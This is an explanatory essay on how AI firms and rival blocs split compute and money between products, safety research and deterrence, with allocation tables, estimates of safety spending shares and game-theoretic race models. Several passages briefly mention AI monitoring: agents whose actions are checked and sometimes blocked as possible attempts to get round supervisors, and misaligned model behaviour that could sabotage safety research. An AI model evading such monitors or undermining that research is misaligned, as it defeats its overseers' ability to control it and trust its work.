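# Dividing Resources Between Commercial AI, Safety and Deterrence in a Race Between Rival Blocs

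## The three uses of money and compute

Companies and governments that develop advanced artificial intelligence have limited money, chips and skilled people, and much of AI policy concerns how they divide these resources. Part goes to commercial AI, which includes the products that earn revenue today and the research behind the next ones. Part goes to safety research, which makes AI models less likely to cause serious harm or escape human control. Part goes to deterrence, which means discouraging a rival from taking an action by making it expect the action to fail or bring unacceptable consequences. The main rivals are the United States and China.

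Neither state acts alone. Each leads a bloc, which also includes the allies and companies whose AI development it can influence. A bloc's AI companies spend most of their money on compute, the computing power of AI chips, which can be measured in chips, in chip-hours or as a share of a company's total. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, because chips are physical objects that officials can track and because chips largely determine what their owner can build.

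The argument over how to divide compute is mainly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Which models count as frontier changes quickly. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied only to models above a fixed training cost. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months, because the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent a small fraction of that sum on the final training run behind a leading model.

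### One bloc with 100 units

Imagine a bloc that controls 100 units of compute and divides them as follows. The numbers are invented and describe no real country.

| Use | Units | What it buys | Who benefits | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 45 | Answers, code and other paid work from existing models | Customers and shareholders | At once |
| Capability research | 40 | Stronger models | The company that finishes first, then its customers and its state | After months |
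| Safety research | 10 | Knowledge and safeguards that reduce later danger | Everyone a failure could reach, rivals included | Over years, if the work comes early |
| Deterrence | 5 | A rival's belief that an attack or a bid for dominance would fail | The bloc's population | For as long as the threat is credible |

A unit of safety research produces nothing that anyone can buy, so its value depends on whether effort can reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that it can. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, a unit spent on safety early protects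 more than one spent late, because safety knowledge lowers the risk from every later model.

A table of compute represents deterrence poorly, because deterrence mostly requires money and skilled people. It needs intelligence officers to watch rival projects, engineers to prepare cyberattacks, and diplomats to make clear which acts would bring a response. The 5 units of compute in the example might run AI that searches an opponent's networks for weaknesses. A bloc can therefore strengthen deterrence a good deal without taking many chips from other uses, although it will compete with the AI companies for some of the same specialists.

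The other uses draw on the same chips. Anthropic told prospective investors in 2026 that its compute forms "a single, fungible pool" which it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use, and that demand had historically exceeded its supply. The economist Li Gan builds on this point in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), noting that chips used for safety research cannot serve customers or train a stronger model at the same time. The pool is less flexible over longer periods. Anthropic also warned that if its needs changed, it might be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to them.

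### Customers and capability research

"Commercial spending" covers both serving customers and capability research. Serving customers is inference, or running a trained model to do work, and is usually called external inference when the work is for paying or outside customers. Capability research makes models more able by training new ones and testing better methods. A company's accountants can reasonably treat both as commercial, since future revenue depends on stronger models, but anyone concerned with safety has good reason to separate them because they affect risk in different ways.

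Gan distinguishes two sources of danger. One builds up while a model of a given capability is in use, because each month brings new opportunities for people to misuse it or for the model to act against its developers' intentions. The other comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous however slowly the developer proceeds. If the bloc moves 10 of its units from capability research to serving customers, existing models do more work, which probably means more small incidents, but the worst thing they can do stays the same. The next, more dangerous model arrives later, so safety researchers have longer to prepare for it. The delay also carries risk, because the bloc spends longer exposed to the models it already has.

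The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, relies on this distinction in its advice to the US government. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose that if the automation of AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk, the government should encourage companies to move chips and staff out of the riskiest internal research. Some would go to safety work, and the rest to inference and new applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. They add that serving customers narrows the gap between what a company can do and what the public can do, which opens when the company keeps its strongest models for internal research.

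In practice the categories overlap. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes how a company could train its next model on logs of customer use, or arrange for an outside firm to generate training data on its models and sell the data back. Compute that the company books as customer service would then be used for capability research. The paper also predicts that most research will mix safety and capability work. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Real accounts therefore couldn't separate these uses as cleanly as the 40 and the 10 in the table do.

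### Costs that fall on others

A company has selfish reasons to spend on safety, but they are weaker than the public's reasons because the company doesn't bear all the losses its choices cause. Economists call the losses that fall on others externalities. Suppose spending 2 more units on safety research would avert expected losses of 10 units, only 1 of which would fall on the company. A company that considered only its own accounts would decline to spend 2 to save 1, even though the research would leave everyone together 8 units better off.

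In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that an AI catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole insurance industry, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A company can lose no more than everything it owns, so others bear any loss beyond that. The threat of lawsuits partly corrects the company's incentive to take precautions. Winter and Bullock think that without this threat an AI company would probably take less precaution than society would want, and they doubt that existing liability law sets the incentive correctly.

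Another remedy is to change the company's purpose. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Winter and Bullock are unimpressed by such arrangements and write that clever governance structures have so far "failed spectacularly". A duty to balance interests lets the company's directors decide how much weight each interest gets, and they still have to keep up with competitors that have no such duty.

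States face the same problem with each other. If one bloc loses control of a powerful AI system, the harm will spread beyond its borders, but its government answers only to its own population.

### How the uses depend on each other

The four rows of the table do not compete for a fixed sum, because what happens in one row changes the total. Revenue from customers pays for next year's chips, including the ones that safety researchers use, and capability research protects that revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes the company's core business plan to be AI that speeds up its own development. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A company in that position will find it hard to cut capability research for the sake of safety, since a fall in revenue would shrink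 the safety budget too.

Commercial AI also depends on safety. A serious accident could cost a company its customers and bring on regulation much harsher than anything it would have accepted beforehand; Fist and colleagues cite a recent proposal in Congress to ban new AI data centres. A less obvious risk is to the company's own code and research. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so the 10 units of safety research are only as trustworthy as the models that perform it. Nolan quotes the company's warning that misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend, could undermine that work and introduce weaknesses into future models.

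AI companies and governments also need each other, though the relationship is sometimes strained. Anthropic refused to permit every lawful use of its models by the US Department of War, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic has told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases.

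A lead is the time a trailing developer would need to reach the leader's present capability, and it gives the leading bloc time to be cautious. In a set of scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it has first defended its advantage in compute. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, stress that a government watching its rival approach overwhelming superiority has reason to fear both that the rival will lose control of its AI and that it will keep control. Either fear gives the government a motive to speed up its own programme or sabotage its rival's. The two views are probably compatible, because a modest lead leaves room to negotiate, while a lead that looks as if it may become permanent gives the trailing side a reason to act before it is too late.

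Poor security can erase a lead. The AI Futures Project judges that US companies are far from able to keep out another state's intelligence services, so if a bloc races to a dangerous capability, its rival might steal it soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could leave the bloc further ahead when its lead matters most.

### When one aim takes everything

Hendrycks and colleagues examine three strategies that each push a single aim to its limit, and find that each defeats itself.

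A government that puts no restrictions on commerce lets its companies sell advanced chips to any buyer and publish the weights of their best models, the learned numbers that anyone with enough hardware can use to run a copy. It does not check whether a model can help to make weapons. Sales may rise for a while, but the rival obtains the chips and the models, terrorists obtain the models, and the bloc loses the advantage that the policy was supposed to protect.

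A bloc that cares only about safety might halt development and trust its rival to do the same. But armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger such a halt, including hacking, and without a way to check compliance each side will suspect the other of continuing in secret. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also objects that declining to build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. These objections are less conclusive than they seem, because serious advocates of a pause do not usually propose to rely on trust. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants an early pause followed by hard bargaining for an international agreement. If the bargaining failed, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would resume development as slowly as the bloc could without losing to China.

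In the third case, a bloc seeks security through superiority by putting all its AI chips into one government project to build AI that no opponent could challenge. Satellites would spot the site easily, and missiles could reach it. The rival would have to choose between permanent subordination and attacking while an attack could still work, so the project would encourage the aggression it was meant to deter.

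### The view that safety costs little

Winter and Bullock think the conflict is overstated, and reject the assumption that making AI safer must slow it down. Under their alternative, "radical optionality", governments would avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that a technology with such military uses will need government oversight at some point, and that competent oversight takes years to build. An unprepared government would probably act late, in a panic and badly, which would hurt the companies along with everyone else.

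Winter and Bullock's measures would take almost nothing from the 85 commercial units in the example. AI companies would report test results to the government in confidence and publish their safety policies, and the law would protect employees who report serious dangers. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Governments would hire experts and test models themselves, and taxpayers would bear most of the expense. More radically, Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on preparation, because they argue that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted could be worth its price.

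Protecting model weights is perhaps the best example of a single expense that serves commerce, safety and deterrence, because it guards the company's product, keeps dangerous models away from criminals and preserves the bloc's lead. Fist and colleagues apply similar reasoning to what they call "low-regret" policies, which should be worth having even if the feared risks never appear. Companies may also find that safety attracts customers. Amodei describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety.

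Winter and Bullock acknowledge that audits burden companies more than reports do, and that badly drafted reporting rules could hold back innovation. They also take seriously the fear that a government will abuse new powers, so they leave an expansion of emergency authority off their list.

The argument is convincing for the measures it covers, but most of them supply information and readiness. They do not move chips from capability research to safety research or give safety researchers more time before the next model arrives. Winter and Bullock allow that preparation may one day stop being enough. By September 2026, five months after their essay, Amodei had concluded that investing in risk prevention would not be enough and that developers must also slow the growth of capabilities. In November Anthropic postponed the initial large-scale training of its next model by at least six weeks to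 improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland thinks even that is far too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

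## Counting what firms and states spend now

There are few public figures on which to base arguments about how much AI companies should spend on safety. The most useful is Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that safety took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) during one week in July. Whether that share is large depends on how one counts.

Anyone doing the count has to pick a unit (money, compute or staff), then a denominator, meaning the total of which safety is a share, and then a definition of safety work. Suppose an AI developer spends $10 billion a year on compute and $2 billion on staff. R&D uses 60 percent of the compute, and 6 percent of that R&D compute goes to research whose only purpose is safety. Safety researchers earn 15 percent of the payroll. The company spends a further $900 million on work that makes its models both safer and easier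 to sell. The numbers are invented, but an honest spokesperson for this company could give any of these answers:

| What the spokesperson counts | Safety's share |
|---|---|
| Payroll | 15% |
| R&D compute | 6% |
| All compute | 3.6% |
| All spending on compute and staff | 5.5% |
| The same, plus work that also helps sales | 13% |

The highest answer is about four times the lowest.

### Choosing a unit

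Compute is the easiest unit for an outsider to check. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic calling it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every job they run and publish the resulting shares of compute. Because a newer Nvidia chip does much more work in an hour than an older one, their procedure weights the hours by type of chip before adding them.

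Safety research often needs few chips. A researcher who reads a model's transcripts for signs of deception uses almost no compute compared with a colleague training the next model. Anthropic made this point itself, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report with the fullest account of how the company arrived at its estimate. A low share of compute is therefore weak evidence of neglect, though it would be stronger if safety researchers were asking for chips and not getting them.

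Counting staff avoids that bias, but the published numbers are vague. Anthropic says hundreds of its people work on safeguards against the risks of AI. In a company of 5,000, "hundreds" could mean 4 percent or 18 percent.

Headcount is also becoming a less useful measure of effort as AI takes over more of the work. Anthropic judged that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. If AI does most of the safety research, a company could double that research without hiring anyone, and safety's share of compute would be a better measure than headcount.

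### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it released to give outsiders a view of how fast AI is advancing. The estimate covers 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

Anthropic calls the figure conservative because, according to IT之家, it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers, which are models that screen conversations for dangerous requests. These omissions may lower the figure a lot, since a classifier may have to run every time a customer uses the main model.

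One week is a short sample. A large training run that week would make safety's share look small even if safety researchers had all the chips they wanted. Gan also describes the labels as best-effort, and notes that Anthropic plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". So the company doesn't routinely keep the accounts needed to calculate the share for a whole year.

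Press accounts disagree about what a second figure from the same week, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 says it is the share of Anthropic's compute for AI-run research that went to safety, which would be twice safety's share of the company's research compute overall. EconoTimes says it is the share of R&D compute that went to AI-run research of every kind, in which case it would not measure safety spending. Given this disagreement, the figure is better left out of the count.

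### Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute

Anthropic uses only part of its compute for R&D. Gan calculates from the company's registration statement that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research and model development, the company's own use of its models, and free users.

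It is reasonable to combine the 73 percent and 6 percent figures because they concern the same company and the July week began less than two weeks after the half-year ended. If all compute not used to serve paying customers went to R&D, and that share was exactly 73 percent, safety would have taken 6 percent of 73 percent, or about 4.4 percent of all compute.

The true share could be lower, because free users and internal use account for some of the 73 percent. It could also be somewhat higher, because 73 percent is a minimum. If R&D took only half of all compute, the share would be 3 percent; if it took all of it, the share would be 6 percent, the maximum under Anthropic's definition of safety. The figures also don't match exactly, because Gan's shares are in dollars and Anthropic's estimate is in compute. About 4 percent is a fair estimate, counting only work that Anthropic labels as safety.

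Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If safety compute made up 4.4 percent of the compute and infrastructure expense, it cost about $390 million, or 2.4 percent of revenue. This excludes safety researchers' salaries.

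Safety's share also depends on what it is measured against. Gan cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025. If a company kept safety at 6 percent of R&D compute through such a change, safety would fall from 4.5 percent to 3 percent of its total compute, without any decision to give it lower priority. A rule based on a share of "research", such as the proposal that a third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety, can therefore require different amounts from two companies of the same size if they devote different shares of their spending to R&D.

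Safety's share is smaller still when measured against all the AI compute in a bloc. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If all five gave 4.4 percent of their compute to safety, that would be at most about 2 percent of the world's AI compute. Much of the compute outside these five runs other companies' products, which may not be very dangerous, so the low figure is less alarming than it looks. But a government that directs only the frontier developers' chips directs a minority of all AI compute.

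### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, as Gan notes, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), spread over four years. The 20 percent did not apply to compute acquired later, and the company's stock of chips was about to grow very fast, so the promise was much smaller than the fifth of all OpenAI's compute that many readers took it to mean.

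Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of chips in July 2023 and its stock then doubled every year. Over four years, it would have had 1,500 unit-years of compute (100, then 200, 400 and 800). If the pledge meant a fifth of all that compute, safety would get 300 unit-years. If it meant setting aside 20 of the original units for the whole period, safety would get 80 unit-years, or about 5 percent of the total, and its share would fall from 20 percent in the first year to 2.5 percent in the last. If it meant a fifth of one year's work from the original stock, spread over four years, safety would get 20 unit-years, or 1.3 percent. Each is a natural reading of some version of the pledge, and the largest amount is fifteen times the smallest.

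The team meant to use the compute lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". People familiar with the team then told Jeremy Kahn of Fortune that it never received anything close to 20 percent and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. They also said OpenAI never settled how to calculate the 20 percent.

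That evidence comes largely from people who had left unhappy, and OpenAI published no figures during the team's existence that could confirm or refute it. Still, the episode is the clearest case of safety researchers wanting chips and being refused them, which a low compute share alone can't show. A better pledge would have named a share of the compute in use each quarter and committed OpenAI to publishing the result, so that any breach would have been public.

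### Work that serves both safety and sales

Anthropic's 6 percent excludes mixed work, which may be most of what a company does about safety. Mixed work includes monitoring. Anthropic checks the actions of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) before those actions take effect. In August 2026 its monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and sends the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers.

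A blocked action might have been an agent's attempt to get round its supervisors or, equally, a clumsy command that would have wiped an engineer's files. Even a company that cared only about profit would pay to prevent the second.

Security and training a model to follow instructions are just as hard to classify as safety or commercial spending. Excluding all such work, as Anthropic did, gives a minimum. If all of it is included, a good deal of ordinary product engineering becomes safety spending, and a company can raise its total by improving its customer service. Splitting each project evenly would be arbitrary. An economist would probably prefer to count only what the company would not have spent for the sake of revenue. That is the right quantity for judging whether a company makes sacrifices for safety, but it depends on what the company would have done otherwise, which outsiders can't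 observe and insiders have reason to describe in the company's favor.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define capability work so that a law or a voluntary commitment could limit the compute it uses. They want a definition that experts would largely agree on and that companies couldn't evade by renaming their projects. They reject the simplest definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capability work, because it would leave the company no compute for safety and would discourage it from giving outsiders access to its models.

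Their compromise makes exceptions for narrowly defined safety work and product development, among other things, and counts doubtful cases as capability. They don't claim to measure what actually speeds up AI, because they think the boundary is too fuzzy.

This is sensible for limiting capability research, because a company might hide such research under another name. It works less well for measuring safety effort, because Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible, and these include many of the most useful safety projects. A regulator would probably need both the compute log, to limit capability research, and something closer to a staff list, to judge safety effort.

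Misclassification also gets worse once money or permission depends on the label. Dean and Larsen would have companies record the type of each job, the person or account behind it, the model and the data, with separate types for monitoring, R&D and customer use. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat such a log without further checks. With stronger auditing, they think the error could fall to about 6 percent. That would be small enough to show whether capability research had fallen from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, as in their illustration, but too large to check reliably a safety share that is itself only 6 percent. Requiring companies to publish whatever they count as safety research would at least let outsiders dispute the classification.

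The difficulty matters more because mixed work filed under safety can bring the next dangerous model closer. Gan studies a regulator who has to fix the shares of compute before knowing how safety research works. In one version of the model, this ignorance raises the chance of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points over what a fully informed regulator could achieve. Learning in advance whether safety work also advances capability would close the gap, but learning whether it is unusually unproductive would not narrow it. The numbers come from an assumed scenario and deserve little weight, but the reasoning applies more widely. If safety work also speeds up capability research, moving compute into it causes less delay than the regulator expects, so the regulator could have moved more.

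### What companies build and what governments buy

The largest sums in AI go into buildings and chips. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion in capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Together the four plan to spend up to about $740 billion, some of it on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

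Adding Anthropic's compute bill to this total would count some spending twice, because Anthropic rents chips from Amazon and Google, and their capital spending already includes that equipment. Promises of future spending should also be counted separately. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 45 years of spending at the rate of early 2026, so the company clearly expects to grow. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the world will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. None of these totals includes a separate figure for safety.

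Government spending on military AI is the nearest available measure of what the United States spends on AI for deterrence, but the total depends heavily on how budgets classify programmes. The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2025. For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September 2026, it asked for $13.4 billion under the new heading of autonomy and autonomous systems. This sevenfold increase overstates the growth in military AI, because about $9.4 billion of the second request was for uncrewed aircraft, many of which would previously have been in ordinary aircraft budgets. Both figures are requests, which Congress can change, and neither includes secret programmes. They also exclude most of what deters a rival, from submarines to diplomats.

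The government bodies that test AI models for danger have tiny budgets by comparison. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American equivalent, then called the AI Safety Institute and since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Spending | Amount | What to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending planned by four technology companies, 2026 | About $740 billion | Includes some non-AI projects; the equipment lasts for years |
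| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | Mostly drones; excludes secret programmes |
| Anthropic's compute, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Overlaps with the technology companies' spending |
| Anthropic's labelled safety compute, first half of 2026 | About $0.4 billion | Derived from one week's estimate; excludes salaries and mixed work |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | £66 million a year | Excludes computing it can use elsewhere in government |
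| US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Up to $10 million | A ceiling for one year |

At their planned rate, the four companies spend the British institute's annual budget roughly every hour. The comparison is a little unfair, since testing a model costs far less than building the data centre that runs it, and a small expert body can influence much richer companies. Still, it suggests that governments could multiply their spending on such bodies many times without noticeably affecting the supply of chips. That money would mostly buy knowledge of the danger, and most of the research that reduces the danger would still depend on what the companies choose to spend.

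### What China publishes

China discloses much less. Its government announces a total for defence each year, about 1.78 trillion yuan for 2025, but no figure for military AI. It publishes no total for AI safety either, and its leading AI companies do not say how they divide compute between safety and capability research. Any claim that China spends a smaller or larger share on safety than the United States is therefore a guess.

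Figures on charitable giving in China don't show how much goes to AI safety, because they don't separate it from other scientific research. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites an estimate that social organizations and Red Cross bodies in China received donations worth 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. Nick Corvino, who wrote about the field for the newsletter ChinaTalk, says that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". He may well be right, but this is one observer's impression.

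Outsiders can at least count papers. Concordia AI, which tracks Chinese work on AI safety, found 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that the Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored about one paper in ten. China therefore has a real safety research community that publishes openly, and most of its main groups are outside the companies that build the models. The list of groups could help people find Chinese scientists to talk to about safety.

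The rise of nearly 60 percent is less reliable than it looks, because it compares two single months and researchers tend to release papers around conference deadlines. Even a steady rise would not show how much money or compute went into the papers. A university group can write a good paper using a few rented chips, and a company can spend heavily on making a model safe without publishing anything. Counting papers would also work badly for the United States, since a count of Anthropic's papers would not have produced anything close to the 6 percent figure.

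## How rivalry draws spending away from safety

Nobody can observe what Anthropic or OpenAI would spend on safety without competitors, so company accounts cannot show how far rivalry explains safety's small share of spending. Economists have studied this with models in which rivals divide their resources between speed and safety. Most of these models share one basic mechanism, but they differ on how strong it is and whether rivals can escape it without an outside authority.

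### A worked example

This example uses invented payoffs. Two rivals have equal resources, and each puts a fraction x into speed and the rest into safety. A rival's chance of winning is its share of the two rivals' total speed. The winner's system fails with probability equal to the winner's x, so a rival that puts 10 percent into speed and wins has a 10 percent chance of disaster. Each rival values its own safe win at 1, a safe win by the other side at b (between 0 and 1), and a failure by either side at 0.

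If one rival chooses x and the other chooses y, the first rival's expected payoff is

(x(1 − x) + b·y(1 − y)) / (x + y)

The first rival's best choice of x is where a little more speed would neither raise nor lower this payoff. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − 2x)(x + y) = x(1 − x) + b·y(1 − y)

The rivals are identical, so we can look for a solution in which y equals x. Dividing by x then leaves 2(1 − 2x) = (1 + b)(1 − x), and therefore

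x = (1 − b)/(3 − b)

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither rival can gain by changing its choice alone. Because both rivals choose the same x, x is also the probability of failure. If each side places no value on a safe win by its rival (b = 0), the risk is 33 percent. The risk falls to 20 percent if each side values a rival's safe win half as much as its own (b = 0.5), and to zero if it values both equally (b = 1).

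Both rivals would be better off if both were more cautious, but an agreement to limit speed can fail even if neither is reckless, because each can gain by secretly breaking it. With b = 0, each rival expects a payoff of 0.33 in equilibrium and would expect 0.45 if both kept speed to 10 percent. If one then secretly raised its speed to 23 percent, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 70 percent and its expected payoff to 0.54, while the other's expected payoff would fall to 0.27.

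With n rivals and b = 0, the same steps give x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1). A third rival raises the risk from 33 to 40 percent, and ten rivals bring it to 47 percent. Extra speed is worth more when there are more rivals. A rival that doubles its speed raises its chance of winning by a third against one equal opponent, from 1/2 to 2/3, and by half against two, from 1/3 to 1/2.

### Enmity and information

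*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) contains the best-known model of this kind. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds AI first, and that AI is safe with probability equal to that team's s. A team receives 1 if it builds safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. When e is 1, losing is as bad as disaster, which corresponds to b = 0 in the worked example.

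The maximum μ shows how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 2, the gap between the ablest and weakest possible teams is twice as large as anything a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. For that case, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
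|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk rises with enmity between teams, and usually with the number of teams. Adding teams does not raise risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

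More surprisingly, knowing rivals' capability can make a team less careful. A team that does not know where it stands gains little from skipping precautions, because it will probably win or lose by too wide a margin for them to matter. A leader that can see everyone's capability knows exactly how much caution it can take without losing its lead. It sets its level of precautions equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it takes 30 percent of the possible precautions and accepts a 70 percent risk of disaster.

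In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), restraint is harder to sustain when companies' capabilities stay hidden until release, because a company can then build a large lead before its rival responds. This is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues' result seems to imply, which is that AI companies should not be asked to reveal how capable their unreleased models are. The models differ mainly in timing. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once, so information only tells them how much risk is worth taking. Fudenberg and Koh's two companies adjust their speed continuously, so they can also use information to respond to each other's moves. Real AI companies revise their plans all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide on this point.

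Enmity also depends on how the winner uses the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model of Armstrong and colleagues a pledge that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Rivals who value those causes have less reason to fear losing. In the worked example with b = 0, if both rivals pledged half the prize to causes that each valued as highly as its own profit, b would rise to 0.5 and the risk would fall from 33 to 20 percent. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its pledge.

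### The number of companies and their resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. They find that if more companies share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives.

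They then identify a critical number of companies above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. Companies race even when there are more than this number. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

The worked example gives a similar result if every rival loses an amount D after a failure, instead of being left with 0. With b = 0, the equilibrium becomes x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1 + nD). If D is 10, two rivals accept a risk of about 4 percent, and each still expects a slight gain. Three rivals accept about 6 percent, and each expects to lose 0.26. All three would be better off if nobody raced, but a rival that dropped out while the other two continued would expect to lose at least 0.43, so it stays in.

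In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. Extra resources make AGI more dangerous above that number and can make it safer below it. The safety gain probably arises because a company that expects to gain from AGI spends some of the extra resources on protecting that gain. A limit on chips could therefore reduce safety in one industry and improve it in another. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. Using the result would require knowing whether today's industry is above or below the critical number, which presumably depends on how bad company leaders think a failure would be for them.

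### The "suicide region"

In the worked example, a larger catastrophe makes the rivals more careful. With two rivals, a D of 1 cuts the equilibrium risk from 33 to 20 percent, and a D of 10 cuts it to 4 percent. But Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference in the race to AGI.

Tan considers two states that are both able to deploy AGI. The system is safe with probability π and, if safe, creates value V. Deploying it costs I. The state that deploys second gets a share S of the value, and an unsafe system costs both states D. Their expected payoffs are:

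- Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state will prefer to go first whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

If I = 10, π = 0.5 and S = 0, so that the winner gets everything, each state prefers to deploy first once AGI is worth more than 20. But if D is 100, deploying has a positive expected value only when AGI is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the suicide region, because each state deploys there even though it expects to lose by doing so. If D is 1,000, the region stretches from 20 to 1,020, because a worse catastrophe raises the value AGI must have for deployment to be worthwhile but doesn't change the value at which each state deploys.

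Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive. The more destructive a war would be, the more reason both sides have to hold back.

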